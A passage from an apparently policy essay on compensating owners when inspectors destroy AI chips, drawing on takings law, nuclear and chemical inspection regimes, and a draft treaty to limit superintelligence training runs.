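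Officials destroyed the books and the fish because they thought them harmful, and the fish farmers had entered a business with a known risk of disease. A randomly selected chip may be genuine, and inspectors destroy it only to learn about others, so the argument for compensation is much stronger. If the chip turns out to be counterfeit, however, the authority can argue that the owner has lost something it had no right to sell or use.

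These rights don't come with a procedure for claiming compensation. EU institutions have to pay for damage they cause unlawfully, but generally only if they seriously breached a rule that protects individuals. In *FIAMM* (2008), the Court of Justice declined to recognise a general right to compensation for losses caused by lawful EU legislation. If EU lawmakers gave the AI Office the power to destroy hardware, it would be better to include a payment rule in the same law than to leave the first affected operator to argue for compensation under Article 17.

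### The rule for goods inspections in Britain

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 is a useful model because it combines inspection powers with compensation. Schedule 5 lets trading standards officers and other enforcers buy products, enter business premises, inspect goods, and seize them for testing. Officers can require someone to open a container or give access to an electronic device, and can break the container open themselves if that person refuses, but only as far as reasonably necessary.

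If an enforcer tests the goods and then starts certain proceedings, it must tell the people concerned the results. It must also let them arrange their own test of the goods if this is reasonably practicable. This right has little practical value if the first laboratory has used up the only sample.

The enforcer must compensate anyone with an interest in seized goods for loss or damage caused by the seizure and detention, on two conditions:

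1. The goods have not disclosed a breach of the legislation.
2. The officer didn't seize them because of neglect or default by the person asking for compensation.

An arbitrator settles disputes about the right to payment or the amount. Owners don't have to prove that the officers were careless, so they are much better protected than under US federal law. The phrase "anyone with an interest" also suits AI hardware, because a rack may have an owner, a customer who rents it and a lender with a claim on it. A GB300 rack in Shanghai, for example, served as collateral.

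The Schedule would still need changes before it could work for chips. Because the payment rule covers seizure and detention, it doesn't clearly apply to a server that officers break during a visit but don't take away. Under the first condition, a data centre could also lose its claim if a customer used its rented chips to break a rule, even if it had checked the customer carefully.

### Whether a violation should cancel payment

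A new inspection law could require the government to pay for damage in every case, or only when inspectors find no violation, as in Britain. The main objection to paying everyone is that taxpayers would be buying new chips for smugglers, which would be hard to defend in a case like the alleged replica scheme.

But cancelling payment after any violation would give inspectors a reason to keep looking until they found one. An operator that filed one inventory late could lose $9.7 million in compensation for 294 chips that a laboratory had destroyed. Even if three of those chips turned out to be altered, the other 291 would still have been genuine, and destroying them would have cost their owner or owners just as much.

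The better rule is for the government to pay promptly for every damaged chip, then recover the money from whoever caused the need for the test. To recover it, the government would need a court to find that this person tampered with the chips, knew about the tampering, or seriously neglected a duty to prevent it. If the chips were rented and the customer was responsible, the owner would keep the money. Filing a form late would lead to a fine but would not affect payment for the hardware.

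Some violators will disappear before the government can recover anything. The law can reduce that risk by letting a judge withhold payment when there is already strong evidence against the claimant. An owner who has shipped the real servers to China is unlikely to seek compensation for the replicas, because the claim would require proof of ownership and a serial number.

Vattel's worry about the public finances applies less here than in wartime, because the regulator decides how many chips to destroy. Destroying three Hopper chips would cost BIS about 0.04% of its $235 million budget for fiscal year 2026. Destroying 294 would cost about 4%, which is a good reason to consider carefully whether the test is necessary.

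A regulator with a tight budget might then avoid destructive tests even when it needs them. Paying from a central fund would prevent this, but would also make destruction seem free to the people who order it. As a reasonable compromise, the regulator could pay for the first few chips in each investigation, and the fund could cover larger samples that a judge has approved.

If operators had to rely on insurance, as critics could also suggest, they would still be paying for a public programme through their premiums. Insurers usually exclude damage by the government from homeowners' policies, as Sotomayor points out, and Pena's insurer refused to pay for the print shop, though large operators may be able to negotiate special cover. Inverse Condemnation, a property lawyer's blog, reports that courts have cited the availability of insurance as a reason to deny compensation, and disagrees with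 that reasoning.

### What to pay for

Federal courts normally base compensation on fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay. In June 2026, the Supreme Court allowed an exception for tax foreclosures. A Michigan county had earlier valued a house at $194,400 but sold it for about $76,000 over a debt of some $2,200. The owner's estate was entitled only to what remained of the auction price, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Issues Terrible Takings Decision in Pung v. Isabella County* (2026). The article, whose writer had filed a brief in the case, argues that compensation should reflect the owner's loss rather than the government's gain.

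That principle matters for a chip because the government gains almost nothing it could sell. CBS News reports that Chicago sold one of the seized cars for $273 as scrap. A stripped chip would bring in far less, so a law that based compensation on the government's proceeds would give the owner only a trivial payment.

Suppose inspectors destroy a two-year-old H200 card from an eight-card server. The table uses a purchase price of $33,000, a working life of four years and a rental price of $3 per chip-hour.

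| Loss | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A card of the same age | Half the purchase price | $16,500 |
| A new card | Full purchase price | $33,000 |
| Server off for two hours while technicians fit a spare | 8 × 2 × $3 | $48 |
| Server off for three weeks because there is no spare | 8 × 504 × $3 | $12,096 |
| A mistake that stops a 10,000-chip training run for three hours | 10,000 × 3 × $3 | $90,000 |

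Market value is the fairest measure for the card itself, since an operator who got a new card for a used one would make a profit. But dealers may have no used cards to sell, or may charge as much for them as for new ones during a shortage. The law should therefore let the government provide an equivalent working card. If it can't do so within a few days, it should pay whatever a replacement costs.

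The government should pay to repair a broken connector or board, or to replace it if that is cheaper. In Baker's case, the Fifth Circuit accepted evidence of repair and replacement costs and rejected the city's argument that she had to prove the market value of her belongings. Inspectors should also pay for any warranty cover that the operator loses because of their work.

Lost computing time is harder to settle. Federal takings awards usually leave out lost profits, and an operator could exaggerate the losses from releasing a model a week late. But ignoring idle time would leave out the largest loss in the table. The law could base compensation on rental value, as courts often do when the government takes property for a limited period. It could set a rate per chip-hour for each type of chip, updated every quarter, and require payment for the hours the chips were out of use.

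A fixed rate will sometimes be too low, for instance if an interrupted training run has to go back to an old checkpoint. The operator could claim the extra hours by producing its logs. It should not be paid for hours it could have avoided losing by using an available spare or saving a checkpoint when inspectors gave it the chance. The scheme should not cover profits lost because a product was delayed, unless inspectors ignored the order or were grossly careless.

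### Approval, witnesses and matching samples

Any test that will destroy a chip should require a judge's approval. As in disputes over evidence, the judge should ask whether the test is necessary and whether a less destructive one would do. The judge can appoint an independent engineer if, as regulators may object, judges know too little about semiconductors to question the laboratory's requests. Regulators may also object to the delay, but it does little harm because a chip in a sealed bag doesn't change, and an operator with a spare loses almost nothing by waiting two weeks.

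In the United States, judicial approval also helps if an owner later claims that the destruction was unreasonable, because the order records what the inspectors knew at the time and why they chose that method. The order should state the compensation rate, so that the two sides don't argue about it after the chip is destroyed.

The owner should be allowed to send an expert to watch the test, but the expert might learn how the laboratory detects tampering and use that to hide it better next time. The manufacturer may also object to a customer seeing its circuits. The law can address both concerns by letting the owner choose an expert from an approved list. The expert would sign a confidentiality agreement and could report mistakes in the method without describing the circuits. If that would still reveal too much, the judge could receive a sealed video instead, though this is a weaker substitute.

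A matching sample lets the owner check the result in another laboratory. If the suspected change is in a shared design, the sample can be a second chip made from the same masks. No true match exists when the suspected tampering is to a single chip, but the right to a sample is still useful because the laboratory can leave part of the silicon untouched and give the owner the raw images and measurements. If the test will destroy the whole area of interest, the judge should know this beforehand and require stronger evidence.

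These safeguards matter because the test result may support a prosecution or a ban on buying more chips, which would cost the owner far more than the $33,000 chip being tested. That can justify paying for an expert, an engineer and a second laboratory, though the expense could seem excessive for one chip. If the regulator bought the chip from a dealer, the law could drop the hearing, since no operator loses any property.

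### When danger can't wait

Inspectors may sometimes have to act before they can reach a judge. If smoke is coming from a rack, or software on the cluster is attacking a hospital's network, they should be able to have the power cut immediately. An exception for urgent danger should allow steps like this, but only if there is an immediate threat to people or essential services, and it should require a report to a judge within 24 hours.

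Officials could interpret "urgent" too broadly, particularly if they see AI itself as the danger. The exception should therefore end as soon as the power is off, and it should never cover a teardown. A chip can't cause harm once it is out of the machine, so there is time to ask for permission to destroy it.

The remaining dispute is whether the owner should be paid after a real emergency. Under the Fifth and Ninth Circuits' decisions, the Takings Clause would probably not require payment. The argument for following those decisions is that officials who worry about the cost of compensation may hesitate when they need to act quickly. At $3 per chip-hour, shutting down 10,000 chips for a day would cost $720,000.

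Texas has shown that a government can compensate innocent owners without accusing its police of wrongdoing, and the officers in Baker's case did not have to pay the award themselves. An inspection law should work the same way. The exception should let inspectors act without prior approval, and a central fund should compensate the owner afterwards, unless the owner caused the danger.

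## Arranging inspections between states

A data center operator in Texas who thinks an inspection order is too broad can ask an American judge to narrow it. If the inspectors work for China, no judge has authority over both governments, and the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both have agreed to let it. Each government also has to consent to inspections, normally by joining a treaty. It can still turn inspectors away later if it is prepared to face sanctions or see the treaty collapse.

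A rival's inspectors are also a security risk to the host. They could memorise a network layout, hide a transmitter in a rack or tamper with a server so that it fails in a crisis. The inspectors' government worries that the host has cleaned up the site or is doing the forbidden work elsewhere.

States have overcome these fears before, though it took time. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the Soviet Union rejected inspections under its first nuclear arms agreements with the United States, in 1972, because it feared espionage. The two sides relied on satellites and spies instead. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari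 in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* The Americans checked every truck that left but could not enter the factory itself.

### Nuclear safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Most inspections are routine. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that how often they happen depends on the type of facility and how much material it handles, so an inspection does not imply suspicion.

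In non-destructive assay, inspectors measure nuclear material without altering it. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation with recognisable energies, so a detector held against a closed container can show what is inside and roughly how much. For destructive analysis, inspectors take a small sample, often only a few grams, and leave the rest with the operator. A laboratory then dissolves the sample and measures it precisely.

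Quick measurements of many containers would reveal that someone had emptied a few of them. To find out whether someone has taken a little from each of many containers, inspectors precisely measure a random sample. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion, much like the target in the chip-sampling examples. It also times its visits to catch a loss before anyone could finish a bomb, which usually means visiting every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material.

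### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

According to Baker, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. States that wanted a bomb built secret facilities instead. Iraq did this while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the agency learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Some of the secret work took place in buildings that inspectors had no mandate to enter at Tuwaitha, a research centre they visited regularly. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that these safeguards missed.

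The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a supplement that states can choose to adopt. It gives inspectors access to many more places, such as uranium mines and centrifuge factories, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. Inspectors can also ask to visit any other location in the country to take environmental samples. They wipe surfaces with a cloth, which a laboratory checks for microscopic particles of nuclear material.

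The host can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, safety or information that would help someone build a weapon. The host might then cover a control panel or keep inspectors out of one room. These limits must not prevent the agency from getting credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. If the host can't open a suspected location at all, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors another way, such as by letting them take samples at an adjacent location.

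Baker found no major failure of safeguards that include the Additional Protocol, but few states have tested them. In Iran, inspectors used the Protocol to take samples at three undeclared sites and found uranium particles at all of them. The process can be slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still checking 60 of the 132 states with both a safeguards agreement and the Protocol for undeclared nuclear material or activities.

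Inspections can uncover a violation without stopping a weapons program, as happened in North Korea. Early inspections found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA asked for a special inspection, North Korea refused, and the agency reported it to the UN Security Council. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

### Chemical inspections and the right to cover equipment

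The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). On routine visits, its inspectors check that sites match their declarations. If they want a sample, the plant's staff normally take it while the inspectors watch. The inspectors analyse it on site where possible, and the host can keep a duplicate. If a sample has to leave the site, at least two approved laboratories analyse it.

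Any member can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The host has no right to refuse, but it can negotiate the boundary of the area to be inspected and wait up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country before letting inspectors inside. Meanwhile, the inspectors can watch the exits and search departing vehicles.

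During the visit, the host can:

- remove sensitive papers and log off computers
- shroud displays and equipment, including electronic systems
- limit chemical analysis to whether chemicals listed in the treaty, or their breakdown products, are present
- let inspectors choose a set number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all

If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern by other means.

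Under US–Russian missile treaties, inspectors could count the warhead-carrying parts of a missile while soft covers hid their design. Similar rules would suit a data centre well. An operator could cover screens, cable labels and network switches but leave the serial numbers visible. A covered rack might contain undeclared chips, so inspectors should be able to ask for its power reading.

Choosing rooms at random is less reassuring when undeclared chips could be concentrated in a few of them. Suppose a site has 40 rooms and inspectors may enter five. If ten rooms hold undeclared chips, the inspectors have a 78% chance of entering at least one of them. If all the chips are in one room, the chance falls to 12.5%.

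No state had ever requested a challenge inspection by 2026, when *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* came out. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that states hesitate to accuse a violator backed by a great power. The right to request one may still have deterred some violations, but nobody knows how well it would work against a state that resisted.

The 1998 US law implementing the convention also lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security, and bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Congress would probably want similar exceptions in an AI treaty, and China could then insist on the same.

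### Which methods work for chips

| Task | Nuclear or chemical method | Use for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Count and weigh containers | Good; count trays and match serial numbers |
| Identifying without damage | Measure radiation or test for a chemical | Partial; attestation relies on the chip's key and its manufacturer |
| Sampling | Analyse a few grams | Poor; a teardown uses up a whole chip |
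| Finding past violations | Look for particles on surfaces | Almost none; inspectors need records |
| Protecting secrets | Cover equipment and limit what instruments report | Good for hardware, harder for data |
| Watching exits | Weigh, scan or search vehicles | Good for chips, useless for data sent by cable |

An altered chip might report false information about itself. Radioactive material can't do this, although someone can shield its radiation. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that even a state with extensive resources probably can't prove that an advanced chip is compliant without destroying it. There is also no known way to prove that two such chips are identical, so one chip may not represent the others in the way that a gram of well-mixed powder represents the rest of its drum.

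Inspectors also cannot detect prohibited computations by swabbing equipment for residue. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces that would tell them apart. The same AI chip can train a medical model one day and a cyberweapon the next. Even the INF Treaty's hardest cases were easier in this respect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which the treaty banned. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring a physical difference, because their warhead configurations differed.

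Inspectors who came every three months could also miss an entire training run. In the earlier example, a site with 10,000 chips could train a model past the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. Visits can confirm that the chips are still there, but verifying a limit on training would require continuous monitoring.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that states could set up joint monitoring of data-centre entrances in under two years, since ordinary fences and cameras would mostly be enough. This would be worth doing because it would help inspectors keep count of the chips. New START, the later US–Russian missile treaty, dropped permanent monitoring at factory gates, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful, but monitoring would be more useful for chips because they are far easier than missiles to take out by another door.

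*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that some scholars doubt AI verification can be as robust as nuclear verification. Baker is more optimistic, provided states first develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and start with a limited system they can expand. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones.

### Who should do the inspecting

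Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. They distinguish three models:

- The parties inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.
- The treaty creates a new inspectorate, such as the OPCW.
- The treaty gives the job to an existing organisation, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with the IAEA.

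In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral ones. One likely reason is that two states can easily arrange to visit each other, but a treaty with 100 members has 4,950 pairs of states. Findings from a neutral body are also harder to dismiss as political.

These percentages are probably shares of mechanisms rather than of treaties, because no whole number of treaties out of 33 or fewer comes to 4.9%. A treaty with many mechanisms would therefore affect the figures more. The figures also cover only what states agreed to and don't measure how well it worked.

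For a global AI treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation with three layers:

1. A monitoring network collects data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with readings that operators volunteer.
2. Inspectors visit when the data look wrong or a member asks, and make routine visits to the most important sites.
3. A large enough anomaly triggers a challenge inspection automatically, without any state having to make an accusation.

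The first layer follows past practice, since institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The third layer is the most original and would address the main reason given for why the chemical treaty's powers have gone unused, but it needs a very low rate of false alarms. In the simulations of whole-building power meters, the software had a false-alarm rate of 1% for five-minute periods, or nearly three false alarms a day at each site. An automatic trigger would have to depend on a pattern lasting days, preferably in more than one kind of data.

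Staffing may be just as difficult. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Counting chips and watching technicians doesn't require a top AI researcher, so the inspectorate could save its highest salaries for the few people who review training code.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The most detailed plan for AI inspections between rival states is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI and believe that superintelligence, if built with anything like current methods, could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the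 site. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could add members later, and a technical body would coordinate the inspections.

**Consolidating chips.** Under Article V, members would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities. The eight GPUs in two GB300 trays would exceed that limit. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, but the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Each member would submit a register of chips, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

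The limit is low because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Enforcing it would be hard. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

**Continuous monitoring.** Article VII provides for on-site inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and re-runs of declared work. A permanent presence has some precedent, since the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. Doing this internationally would go well beyond what the IAEA does, which is about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or two to three per facility. Ansari considers physical inspection ready to use now, but too labour-intensive to provide continuous monitoring by itself.

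If the technical body decides it can't verify what some chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. This check is much easier than verifying a computation, because a rack without power can't train anything.

The rule could be very expensive. At $3 per chip-hour, switching off 10,000 chips for a year would cost about $263 million. Since states could probably still get around today's monitoring technology, a strict technical body might have to switch off much of the world's AI hardware on the first day. The draft includes the less drastic option of slowing the connections between chips. Training needs much faster connections than answering queries, at least with 2025 methods, so a cluster with slow cables could continue serving existing models.

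Article X covers challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. Once the Executive Council approves an inspection, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time, officials from another member can watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both the host and the state that requested the inspection must approve the team. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

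A day's notice leaves plenty of time to delete logs. The larger weakness is that the Council decides by consensus. The United States and China are both members, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The chemical treaty has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects.

Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both countries run their own verification, including intelligence gathering, and giving them everything the technical body learns. A veto would itself look suspicious, but the other country would then have to either accept the doubt or take much more drastic action. The draft allows members to sabotage or even attack facilities if they have credible evidence that those facilities are being used to build superintelligence.

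*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests another approach, in which an international judge approves warrants to search suspected sites. The host country would have to consent to the judge's appointment, but not to each search. This would come closest to the judicial review that operators can get at home. A state could still ignore a warrant, but it would be defying a judge whose appointment it had accepted.

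### Intrusiveness and sovereignty

Wasil and colleagues warn that governments may see on-site inspections as a threat to privacy and sovereignty. They expect that a government's willingness to accept inspections will depend on how much it distrusts the other side and how worried it is about AI.

Baker replies that states have accepted similar or worse intrusions. Nearly all states disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Hosts check visiting inspectors' equipment on arrival and escort the inspectors throughout. Baker quotes an IAEA report that found no substantiated case of the agency leaking safeguards information since 1970.

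That record is encouraging, but the agency itself reported it, and an AI model is easier to steal than a reactor because anyone who copies the weights has the finished product. The draft treaty bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices away from training sites, and an operator could reasonably also search inspectors at the door.

Companies may also fear that inspections would put them at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. The same worry arose over nuclear energy, and the nuclear-armed states eased it by volunteering their own commercial plants for IAEA inspection. The United States could do this with commercial data centres before asking other countries to open theirs.

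Inspections are harder to arrange at military and intelligence sites. The draft treaty would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors there. The proposal concedes that members might consider this unfair. It would also give a state that wanted to cheat an obvious place to do it. Lighter access is acceptable only if inspectors can still count the chips and measure the chips' power use. If the host won't allow that, the rule on powering off should apply.

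Smaller countries have a different reason to object, since they would have to accept inspections under a system in which only the United States and China hold a veto, and could be attacked even if they never joined. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, and that the Council can grow. A government that shares their view of the danger may accept this, but one that thinks the danger is remote would be giving up much of its sovereignty for little benefit.

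### When a rival has handled a server

An operator may refuse to reuse a server after a rival's inspectors have handled it, even if they did nothing wrong. Attestation can't rule out every kind of tampering, and reusing a compromised server could put the whole cluster at risk. Harack and colleagues point out that, in some designs, one compromised part inside a secure group of chips could expose large amounts of unencrypted data.

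The simplest solution is for the operator's technicians to do all the handling, as in a domestic inspection. Attestation may still need a direct connection to the tray, and if the states are rivals, connecting the inspector's laptop is a security risk. The two sides could instead jointly build a simple device that passes only the inspector's random number in one direction and the chip's signed answer in the other.

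**Joint custody** helps if a server has to leave the rack. The operator removes the drives and keeps them. Both sides then seal the server, travel with it and guard the room where they examine it, so that neither is alone with it. This assures the inspectors that nobody has swapped the server, and the operator that nobody has added anything to it. The neutral inspection site that Shavit proposed could work this way.

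**Random selection** also protects both sides. It stops the operator from preparing a particular server and the inspectors from picking one because they know what it was running. Random selection can also be used to check the inspectors' own equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends using simple, open designs that both sides have examined and taking apart a random sample of the devices.

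Suppose inspectors bring ten identical sensors and the operator dismantles five. If five of the ten contain hidden transmitters, the operator is almost certain to find one. If only one does, the chance is 50%. Since one transmitter may be enough for a spy, the operator should also keep the remaining sensors off the internet and limit how much data they can send.

**Replacement parts** address any remaining suspicion. The operator installs a spare from its own stock, and the examined server never returns to the sensitive cluster. The examined server could do unclassified work on a separate network, stay under seal as evidence, or go to a jointly supervised destruction site. The spare should not come from the inspecting state, or the operator would have the same suspicion about it. Chinese operators that use American chips may already have that suspicion.

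The treaty should specify who pays to replace servers. At $264,108 each, the price of the servers shipped to Shanghai, replacing three would cost about $790,000 and replacing 60 would cost about $15.8 million.

Replacements also complicate the chip count. Under the draft treaty, a retired chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and moving any chip requires 14 days' notice. A treaty that relied on spares would need an exception to let the operator install them the same day.
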